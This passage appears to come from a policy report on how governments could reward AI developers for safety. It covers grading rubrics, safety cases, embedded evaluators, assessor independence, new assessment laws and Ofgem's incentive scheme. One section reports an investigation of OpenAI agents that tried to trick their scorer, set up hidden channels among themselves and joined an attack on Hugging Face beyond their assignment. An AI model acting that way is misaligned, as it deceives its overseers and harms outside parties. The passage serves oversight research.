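More detailed criteria might make grades more consistent. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes some for safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. The rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators that clarify them. Graders consider whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the developer followed it, whether the developer is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders could check. The paper doesn't grade any frameworks, but it suggests applying the rubric through surveys, audits or Delphi studies, in which experts grade separately, read one another's reasons and grade again.

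SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, has scored AI companies' safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues applied 65 criteria to twelve frameworks, which scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best practices found in the other frameworks could reach 52 per cent.

The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for the safety frameworks section of its own assessment but left the grading to its reviewers, who gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. SaferAI had given the best framework only about a third of the available marks. The companies had revised their frameworks in the meantime, but most of the gap probably comes from the graders' different standards for a good result. An authority would have to decide separately how much money each grade is worth.

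Both exercises grade what companies have written. The Index's reviewers complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", yet Anthropic still had the highest grade for its framework. If rewards were based on frameworks, a company could collect a reward for a strong promise and later withdraw the promise.

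Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index requires much less judgement. It gives a developer one point or none on each of 100 indicators, depending on whether the developer discloses a particular kind of information. Two researchers scored the first edition separately in 2023 and agreed on about 85 per cent of the items before discussing the rest, compared with the just over half expected by chance.

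In the 2025 edition the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had changed some indicators and added several less open companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Graders can agree on these scores because the questions are narrow. The scores measure how open companies are about their models, not how safe the models are.

### What a panel would have to read

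A panel judging whether a model is acceptably safe needs the developer's reasons for thinking it is. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and railways set out such reasons in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The safety case divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

For example, a developer might claim that releasing its model will not noticeably help amateurs make biological weapons. It could support this with three smaller claims: the model refuses dangerous requests, a separate filter catches most of the dangerous answers the model still gives, and the developer fixes new jailbreaks within a day. As evidence, it might report that 20 testers spent 500 hours trying to get useful instructions and obtained only fragments.

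A reviewer would want to know whether any of the testers were biologists, whether they attacked the version the company intends to release, and whether one way of disguising a request could defeat both the model and the filter. The argument also assumes that nobody steals the model and removes its safeguards. The developer never stated that assumption, so a grader who checks only the listed claims would miss it.

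Adding up marks works badly here because one broken step can ruin the whole argument. If nine out of ten steps are sound, the developer scores 90 per cent on a checklist, but the conclusion may still be unsupported. Someone has to judge which steps the conclusion depends on most.

Reviewers can miss dangers too. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Its safety case had missed the danger. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people responsible had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years.

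An AI company's risk report is a similar kind of argument, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what a good reviewer can add. The section covers the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A single grade would not have conveyed both judgements.

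Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's claims about its own safety. This would give evaluators a clear job, but a panel awarding money would also have to grade how ambitious the claims are, as Ofgem did with the electricity system operator's plan.

### Six days at OpenAI

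The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, shows how much reviewers can miss without access. A formula based on incidents would have recorded one break-in. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI to learn more and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

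Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They began looking for ways to trick the automated scorer, and this search led to the attack. Its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined in anyway.

They were also supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Some agents coordinated others' work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

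METR's account suggests two remedies that a count would not: checking that test tasks are possible and making sure that agents can't communicate. If the agents' main aim had been to get the answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on protecting them instead. A panel could later ask whether OpenAI had adopted either of the two remedies.

The investigators needed time as well as access. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice and gave them more data, and they substantially expanded and revised their report. They did not learn until the third visit that a term they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name. They had roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, too many to read in full, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they described as often unreliable.

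The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't access either. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough inquiry requires running every model involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data. The agreed scope left out the three questions that a panel deciding on a safety reward would probably care about most: how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

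OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing. An assessor who needs a company's permission to come back has a similar reason to be lenient.

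The investigation also reveals a weakness of the Index, whose reviewers worked mainly from public documents. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, according to METR's notes on a presentation by the company. The reviewers received their evidence on 3 June and could hardly have known this when they ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its broad testing.

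### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman promised evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access" too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this, which is that outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release, by which time the company might have been using it internally for months, and learned little about how the company monitored it. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it hopes to do this work itself. But the Future of Life Institute found independent support for it when OpenAI told the institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

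Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

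These terms give METR more freedom than it had earlier in the year, when the companies approved which non-public information could appear in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of the August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI named four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and, for the other two assessors, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

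| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Published size or length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people, four months |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two assessments |
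| Goodfire | How models change during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Not given |

Critics said this fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the promise remained unmet.

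Access also depends on whether staff feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

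None of these evaluators gives a grade that determines a payment. Their findings would be excellent evidence for a reward panel, but companies give the evaluators access voluntarily and would have more reason to restrict it if a bad report cost them money.

### The supply of assessors

METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed Anthropic's risk report, and has agreed to assess both Anthropic and OpenAI from the inside. It is very good at this work, but the field's dependence on one small organisation is a problem, because anything METR tends to overlook may be missed at both companies. CNBC describes the available evaluators as a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits.

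Estimates of the wider pool are rough. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a documentary film's claim that fewer than 200 people focus specifically on AI safety. That may be too low, depending on who is included. If it is right, a team of six at each of the nine companies in the Index would need 54 people, more than a quarter of the total. Most of the others already have jobs, many presumably at the companies.

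Finding assessors without ties to the developers is harder still. There seems to be no reliable count of how many have worked for a developer or taken its money, but examples are easy to find. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute found that payments from developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, limited the independence of some outside testing. Anthropic pays directly for the work of another embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and Tom's Guide notes that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

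The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. Such reviewers are easier to find for a panel that reads documents, because a university professor can do that well. But judging how a company trains and monitors its newest models takes practical knowledge that people mostly gain by working at such companies.

Knowledge of a developer's models and safeguards goes out of date quickly. The Hugging Face attack took place less than six weeks after the Index stopped collecting evidence. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report appeared on 5 November but covered the models as they stood on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. Making former employees wait two years before assessing their old company would reduce favouritism, but much of what they knew about its models and safeguards would be obsolete by then.

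## Who may judge, and how a decision can be challenged

Mistral could ignore its F grade from the Future of Life Institute because no public money depended on it. If a government paid developers according to such grades, those who lost out would ask who gave the assessors the right to judge them, and taxpayers might ask the same about the developers who were paid. The government could answer most easily if the assessors had legal authority, gave reasons, treated similar firms alike and had no stake in the result, and if someone else could correct their mistakes.

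### Formulas and panels under the five conditions

Formulas and expert judgement can both have a sound legal basis. A legislature can write a formula into law or let an agency write one. It can also create a panel, if it settles who appoints the members and whether they decide or only recommend, as Ofgem's gas panel did.

A formula shows exactly how the authority got from a score to a sum of money, but not why that score deserved any money. A panel can explain both, but it may not do so. For example, Ofgem's 2021 letter to the gas companies listed the awards without the scores.

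A formula treats firms equally in the sense that two firms with the same score get the same payment, whereas a US bank's rating depended partly on whether a state or a federal examiner assessed it. But a formula also treats firms alike when they differ in a way its author overlooked. For example, a formula written for chatbots would give Mistral's open models a zero for monitoring users.

Conflicts of interest are harder to see in a formula because whoever writes it exercises the discretion in advance. Suppose developer A scores 90 for refusing dangerous requests and 60 for monitoring its users, while developer B scores 70 and 85. If refusals count for 60 per cent of the total and monitoring for the rest, A wins by 78 to 76. If refusals count for 40 per cent, B wins by 79 to 72. A panel that preferred B would have to defend its choice in public, but an official who chose the weights two years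 earlier would never have had to mention either company, even if A's engineers had suggested the 60 per cent figure.

Firms can challenge a formula reward more easily than a discretionary one, at least over the arithmetic and the data. US constitutional law adds to this advantage. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the right to a fair procedure before losing a government benefit protects only people with a legitimate claim to the benefit, which requires more than hoping to receive it. A developer that has met every condition of a formula has a much stronger claim than one whose reward is left to a committee's discretion.

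Courts can review discretionary rewards. In *Burnside-Ott v. Dalton* (1997), a Navy contractor disputed its award fee, although its contract ruled out such disputes. A federal appeals court held that judges could hear the case anyway, but only to decide whether the Navy had used its discretion arbitrarily, and the contractor lost.

Reviewers would do better to look for a definite mistake, such as a wrong fact, ignored evidence or an undeclared interest, and send the case back if they find one, than to make a fresh decision on the merits. If a borderline developer has an even chance with any panel, the right to a second panel raises its chance to 75 per cent. Every losing developer would appeal, and some would win through luck.

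### Whether to publish the criteria

A developer cannot show that assessors misapplied the criteria unless it knows what they are. But knowing them also lets it tailor its application to fit. The gas companies could do this once Ofgem's panel had told them what the best submissions contained.

Secret criteria make this harder, but they also make it nearly impossible to prove that a panel ignored its own rules or changed them after seeing who had applied. Secrecy can also help the best-connected firms, because a developer that hires a former assessor will know things that its smaller rivals don't.

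*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models a middle course. A worker has two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. Workers who also know how much each task pays will concentrate on the easier one. If they don't know which will pay more, they have a reason to work on both. The drawback is risk, since workers who divide their effort sensibly may still have put less of it into the task that the authority rewards more.

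An authority could publish ten topics and draw three at random for testing AI developers. A developer that prepared for only three topics would have a 1 in 120 chance of having picked all three correctly. After the tests, the authority could publish the draw, the scores and its reasons, so that losing developers could challenge them. Random draws work for tests, but not for a criterion like "strong safety culture", which developers can game by saying the right things.

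Losing firms may also want to see why another firm won, which could mean reading that firm's trade secrets or a description of its security weaknesses. An independent reviewer with access to the full file could check the comparison for them, but they would then have to trust the reviewer's conclusion.

### Why influence grows with the reward

Capture is when an assessor comes to serve the firms it is supposed to judge. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models it with a legislature, a regulatory agency and a firm. The agency sometimes finds proof that the firm's costs are low, which would let the legislature cut the firm's profits. The agency can hide this proof but can't forge it. The firm will pay the agency to hide it, up to the amount the firm would lose if the legislature saw it.

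The same reasoning applies to an assessor who finds that a developer's safeguards don't work. Suppose a favourable report is worth B to the developer, and the assessor values each pound the developer spends on influence at k. This is usually well below one, because the developer can't hand over cash and has to use consultancy work, invitations or the prospect of a job. Hiding the problem must then cost the assessor at least

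s = kB

where s covers everything the assessor would lose, including pay and reputation. If an authority can make dishonesty cost £500,000 and k is 0.1, it can safely offer rewards of up to £5 million. If influence is easier and k is 0.25, the limit falls to £2 million. An authority with easily influenced assessors should therefore offer smaller rewards, even if larger ones would produce more safety work from honest firms with honest assessors. This adds to the problem of favouritism discussed earlier, since even an assessor with no favourites may have a price.

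Laffont and Tirole also find that interest groups have more power when they want information hidden than when they want it revealed. A campaign group that wants the truth about a model's safeguards is asking for work the authority already pays the assessor to do.

Job offers are probably the most realistic form of influence on assessors, because AI developers want to hire the people qualified to assess them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's AI safety law, lists where its contributors now work. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and another went to a California state agency. Dean Ball, who advised on the report and proposed the scheme of private oversight described earlier, has joined OpenAI. This doesn't imply that anyone's advice was biased, but an assessor who might later apply to OpenAI has a reason to avoid offending it.

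Large firms can also benefit even when nobody has corrupted the process. Amuse on X, a conservative political newsletter, argues that when assessors are scarce, a company with $5 billion in revenue can keep one on retainer while a laboratory with 12 engineers waits in the queue. The small laboratory could stay out of a reward scheme, but the money would then go to the firms that could afford to apply.

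### Who picks the assessor under the new laws

By December 2026, California, Illinois and Connecticut had passed laws on outside assessment of AI, Congress had a bill, and six companies had made a voluntary agreement with the White House. None of these measures pays developers for safety, but a reward scheme might use the same assessors.

| Measure | Stage reached | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What review exists |
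|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed; state to write the rules by January 2028 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The developer may, at market rates | The state can suspend or end an assessor's designation |
| California AB 1405 | Signed; registration compulsory from January 2029 | The firm under audit | The firm under audit may | The public can report misconduct; an auditor can contest its removal |
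| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits begin in January 2028 | The developer | The developer, as the client | Rules on reporting and publishing audit results |
| H.R. 9925 | Introduced in July 2026 | The developer, from licensed bodies for the largest firms | The developer, though regulations would set funding rules for licensed bodies | Hearings and court review for emergency orders, but no appeal from an assessor's opinion |
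| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | The company | Not specified | No enforcement mechanism |

California's SB 813 lets the state approve assessors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers don't have to use one. Those that do may pay it a reasonable market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result.

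Being assessed brings a developer only a small legal benefit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could cite the audit to show that it had been careful. The clause does not require a good result, so a claimant could presumably use a critical audit against the developer.

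Earlier versions of the bill offered developers more. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes one that would have shielded developers from tort claims if they met the standards of an approved private body. Another, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The signed law defines a covered audit by what state law requires, so a developer gains little extra by going well beyond those requirements.

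Connecticut's law, passed in spring 2026, creates a pilot scheme in which the state may approve up to five IVOs. AI Frontiers reports that their certification would also strengthen a company's defence in court, without fully shielding it from liability. Developers would typically choose and pay these IVOs too.

AB 1405 bars auditors from checking their own work, having a financial interest that would impair their independence, or assigning anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the past 12 months (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor's staff also can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months after the audit ended, but the signed law lets them start negotiating the next day.

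Before California removes an auditor from its register, it must give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The law gives no similar right to a company that thinks an auditor got the facts wrong. This omission matters little while audits are mostly advisory, but it would be serious if an audit decided a £10 million reward.

Illinois went further by making audits compulsory. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it is the first state to require developers to hire an independent third party to check their compliance. The audits are annual (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), and the law also sets rules for the auditor's access to information and for publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

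### What the federal bill would do

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) has two levels of outside checking. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor every year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a federally licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, as well as whether the developer follows them.

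Assessors must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which gives them wide discretion. Two competent IVOs could agree on every fact about a model and still reach opposite conclusions because one expects it to cure more diseases.

An assessment would work as follows:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. It lists any weaknesses and recommends corrections.
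2. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about them.
3. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether this is adequate.
4. The developer sends its response, with that opinion, to the department within 30 days of receiving the original report. It also publishes a redacted version of the report.

The developer therefore gets detailed reasons and a chance to reply, which partly answers the complaint from Amuse on X that a rejected firm may never learn why it failed. But the developer cannot appeal the opinion. The department could order another assessment to check the findings, but the bill gives the developer no right to demand one. Competitors and members of the public would have even less information, because the bill exempts the material the department holds from freedom of information requests.

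Developers have stronger rights if the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order to restrict a model. The developer can apply for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the application and show adequate evidence for the order. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Courts generally can't review a provisional order, but it expires after 45 days at most. It is reasonable for developers to have weaker rights against an IVO's opinion as long as that opinion has no direct consequences. A reward based on the opinion would need something closer to the procedure for emergency orders.

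LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it became law, it would override state rules on the same subjects, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois law among them.

The White House accord is much less specific. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to outside evaluations and to independent board committees that would review progress reports. These commitments are only morally binding, so a company could hire a lenient auditor without breaking any law.

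### Private assessors and their clients

The case for private assessors is that legislators know less about AI than developers do, and that any technical rules legislators write will soon be out of date. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the federal bill because it licenses assessors and avoids writing detailed standards into law. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the IVO model, expects competition to keep assessors improving their methods and the threat of losing their licences to keep them honest.

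However, IVOs compete for the developers' business. AI Frontiers objects that an IVO that depends on developers for its income has a financial reason to be lenient. Rules against paying for a particular result don't remove this reason, because a strict assessor can collect its full fee this year and lose the client next year.

There is good evidence from pollution auditing that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects their honesty, and that governments can improve it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned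 auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the method of payment alone. Measuring smoke again is also easier than repeating an assessment of a safety framework. But an authority could copy the central fund and the random assignment fairly easily if there are enough assessors, though at present there may not be.

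An authority that pays the assessors itself can still pay them in the wrong way. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two kinds of payment. A "bounty" rewards private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator except those that miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

In their model, a regulator can spend money on good tests or do almost nothing, and AI companies see which it has chosen before deciding how careful to be. Suppose good tests cost £1 million, and companies behave safely only when they face them. Under the bounty, a regulator that invests in good tests loses £1 million, because every company behaves safely and it catches nobody. A regulator that does almost nothing also catches nobody, but loses no money. Regulators therefore stop investing in tests, and companies stop being careful.

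Under the vigilant scheme, a good regulator receives the payment and keeps what is left after its costs. A lazy one loses the payment when the government discovers what it missed. If the government discovers every failure, any payment above £1 million makes good tests worthwhile. If the government discovers only one in ten, the payment must exceed £10 million, because a lazy regulator usually keeps the payment. Bova and colleagues therefore want the government to keep a strong monitoring capacity of its own. They also warn that payments that are too generous can slow down companies whose models carry little risk.

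The federal bill uses licensing as a vigilant incentive. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had already identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This might encourage IVOs to list every weakness they can think of, so that nobody could later accuse them of missing one. They would risk little beyond the licence, since the bill protects them from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

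### Letting insurers judge

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer assessing the risk has its own money at stake. If a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, an insurer needs an annual premium of at least $10 million to break even. A safeguard that halves the risk could cut that premium by up to $5 million a year. The saving works like a performance reward, but the government doesn't have to pay it or choose a formula. A developer could still look for the most lenient insurer, but an insurer that was too lenient would lose money.

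Insurers have this incentive only up to the limit of the policy. If the policy covers $1 billion and an accident would cost $50 billion, a safeguard that reduces the damage to $5 billion saves the public $45 billion, but the insurer would still pay the full $1 billion and so would have no reason to offer a discount for it. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to price from, so for the worst risks they would have to rely on much the same expert judgement as a panel. A developer unhappy with its premium can try another insurer, which is quicker than an appeal but may not help if only two or three companies offer cover.

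### When the government is the judge

According to Amuse on X, Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models because he thinks private audits are not enough. Government assessors don't need to please clients, but they answer to politicians. A 2026 dispute over military purchasing shows why that worries some developers.

Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Early in 2026, the department asked the company to allow all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk,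 a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage or compromise government systems.

The department argued that the law and the military chain of command, not the vendor, should decide how the armed forces use a tool. It denied wanting to carry out unlawful surveillance and said it could not depend on a supplier that might restrict its software during an operation. Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. The company said the government was free to buy from someone else but was punishing Anthropic for stating its views.

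Two courts reached different interim decisions. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco blocked the president's directive and the designation before her. She found it likely that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation, made under another purchasing law, while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the military's control over its suppliers during a conflict than to Anthropic's financial losses.

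The department was choosing a supplier on its own terms, not assessing anyone's safety work. But priority in federal purchasing is one of the rewards Arbel proposes, and a company could hardly rely on it if it might lose all its federal business in a disagreement over its safety restrictions. A formula for the preference would not have solved this, because the government used separate powers to exclude the company. To make the reward dependable, a legislature would have to limit those powers too, or at least require notice and a hearing before officials use them.

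### Legal limits on handing over the decision

A government that wants to keep politicians out of the decision can't simply hand it to a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. But a private body may help if a public agency keeps control. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court accepted a private company's role in running a telecommunications subsidy fund because the federal regulator had the final say. A reward scheme would be legally safer if an IVO made recommendations and an agency decided than if the IVO's verdict were binding.

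The EU's limits on delegation come from *Meroni* (1958), in which its Court of Justice allowed clearly defined executive powers to be delegated, but not wide discretion over policy. The Court was more flexible in a 2014 case on short selling, letting an EU financial agency exercise some discretion because the legislation set precise conditions and courts could review the result. An outside body could probably check whether a developer had reached one of Rehse and colleagues' milestones. It would be riskier to let that body decide how much of a model's usefulness to give up for safety, and what that is worth in euros.

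## Schemes that combine formulas with judgement

An authority can use a formula for the things it can measure well and leave the rest to experts. Ofgem tried to do this for the six companies that run Britain's local electricity grids. When demand grows, these companies can lay bigger cables, but paying some customers to use less power at busy times is often cheaper. The industry calls the planning, forecasting and trading this requires "distribution system operation". Ofgem's draft rules, the *Distribution System Operation Incentive Governance Document* (2022), based 40 per cent of the reward on a satisfaction survey of organisations that deal with the companies, 40 per cent on an expert panel and 20 per cent on three measurements of results.

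### Why Ofgem never used the measurements

Ofgem planned to collect data in 2023–24 and start paying for measured results the year after. It abandoned the plan after six months of work with the companies, for reasons set out in Ofgem's *RIIO-ED2 Distribution System Operation Incentive metrics decision* (2024). Each measurement had a different problem:

- **Putting off construction.** Ofgem wanted to measure how far companies used flexible customers instead of building. Of the 14 licence areas, four had no past data and three reported results well above 100 per cent.
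- **Forecasting.** This measured how accurately companies predicted the load on small local transformers. Every area started above 95 per cent. If Ofgem had set a common target at the average, 11 areas would have beaten it without improving.
- **Restricting customers.** Some customers have connections that let the company limit their power when the grid is full. Ofgem wanted companies to do this less, but only seven areas had past data, and five of those had few such connections. Restrictions also become more common as more of these customers connect, so a poorly chosen target might have rewarded companies for connecting fewer of them.

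Two respondents, including UK Power Networks, wanted Ofgem to fix the measurements and introduce them later in the five-year price control. Ofgem replied that the measurements could not be ready before the final year, which would be too late to learn from them. It decided that companies should report the figures without being paid for them, so that it could set better targets from 2028.

This is discouraging for anyone designing a formula for AI safety. Ofgem was measuring physical equipment, had 14 areas to compare and could require companies to hand over their data. An AI authority would probably have fewer firms to compare and less agreement about what to measure. But Ofgem's trial year prevented it from paying for bad numbers, and an AI authority could run a trial year too.

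Ofgem first proposed giving all of the 20 per cent to the panel, but SP Energy Networks, Electricity North West and two other respondents wanted the survey to get at least a share. Ofgem split it equally, so the survey and the panel now count for half each. Northern Powergrid wanted to remove the money altogether because it feared that the panel would reward the best submission rather than the most effective company. Ofgem replied that panels promote transparency and that the evidence companies present should decide the result.

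### From scores to payments

The survey asks five questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 10. Ofgem's *Modification of the Special Condition (“SpC”) 1.2 and 4.8* (2024), which amended the companies' licences, sets out how scores convert into rewards and penalties. The target is 7.7, with a dead band from 7.5 to 7.9 in which the company neither gains nor loses. Above 7.9 the reward rises in a straight line to its maximum at 9.0. Below 7.5 the penalty grows to its maximum at 6.4. The largest penalty is half the largest reward.

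Northern Powergrid scored 8.08 in 2024–25. Its two licences together pay £2.805 million for each point above the dead band, so it earned

(8.08 − 7.90) × £2.805 million = £0.50 million

The panel's rule has the same shape but different thresholds. The dead band runs from 5 to 6, the maximum reward starts at 8, and the maximum penalty applies at 3 or below. The panel gave Northern Powergrid 7.34, and the rate was £1.542 million a point:

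(7.34 − 6.00) × £1.542 million = £2.07 million

The table shows the scores and awards in Ofgem's *Distribution System Operation (DSO) Incentive Report* (2025).

| Company | Survey score | Survey award | Panel score | Panel award | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Grid | 9.03 | £7.46m | 8.45 | £7.46m | £14.92m |
| UK Power Networks | 9.59 | £5.53m | 9.36 | £5.53m | £11.05m |
| Scottish and Southern | 8.53 | £2.05m | 7.81 | £3.24m | £5.29m |
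| SP Energy Networks | 9.02 | £3.51m | 6.08 | £0.14m | £3.65m |
| Northern Powergrid | 8.08 | £0.50m | 7.34 | £2.07m | £2.57m |
| Electricity North West | 8.86 | £1.52m | 6.71 | £0.62m | £2.14m |

UK Power Networks had the best scores but received less than National Grid because the maximum depends on the size of the company.

Northern Powergrid came last in the survey, with a score of 8.08, and fourth with the panel, with 7.34. It still earned four times as much from the panel, because the panel's rewards start at a much lower score. A score of 7.34 would have cost it about £220,000 under the survey's rule, while 8.08 would have earned it the maximum of £3.09 million under the panel's. The people who chose the thresholds therefore influenced the result as much as the customers and experts who gave the scores.

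The survey and the panel agreed on the best two companies but ranked the other four in almost the opposite order. SP Energy Networks earned the maximum from its customers and almost nothing from the experts. The two groups were judging different things, since customers described their own experience and the panel wanted evidence of benefits, though one group may also have been wrong. A scheme that used only the survey or only the panel would have given some companies very different rewards.

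A fixed conversion rule also lets outsiders check the payment after experts have given their scores. Ofgem's summary table lists SP Energy Networks' panel award as £1.78 million, while two later tables list it as £0.14 million. Another table understates Scottish and Southern's award by £1 million. Anyone can apply the licence formula to the published scores to get the correct figures, which are £0.14 million for SP Energy Networks and £3.24 million for Scottish and Southern.

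### How the survey and the panel reach their scores

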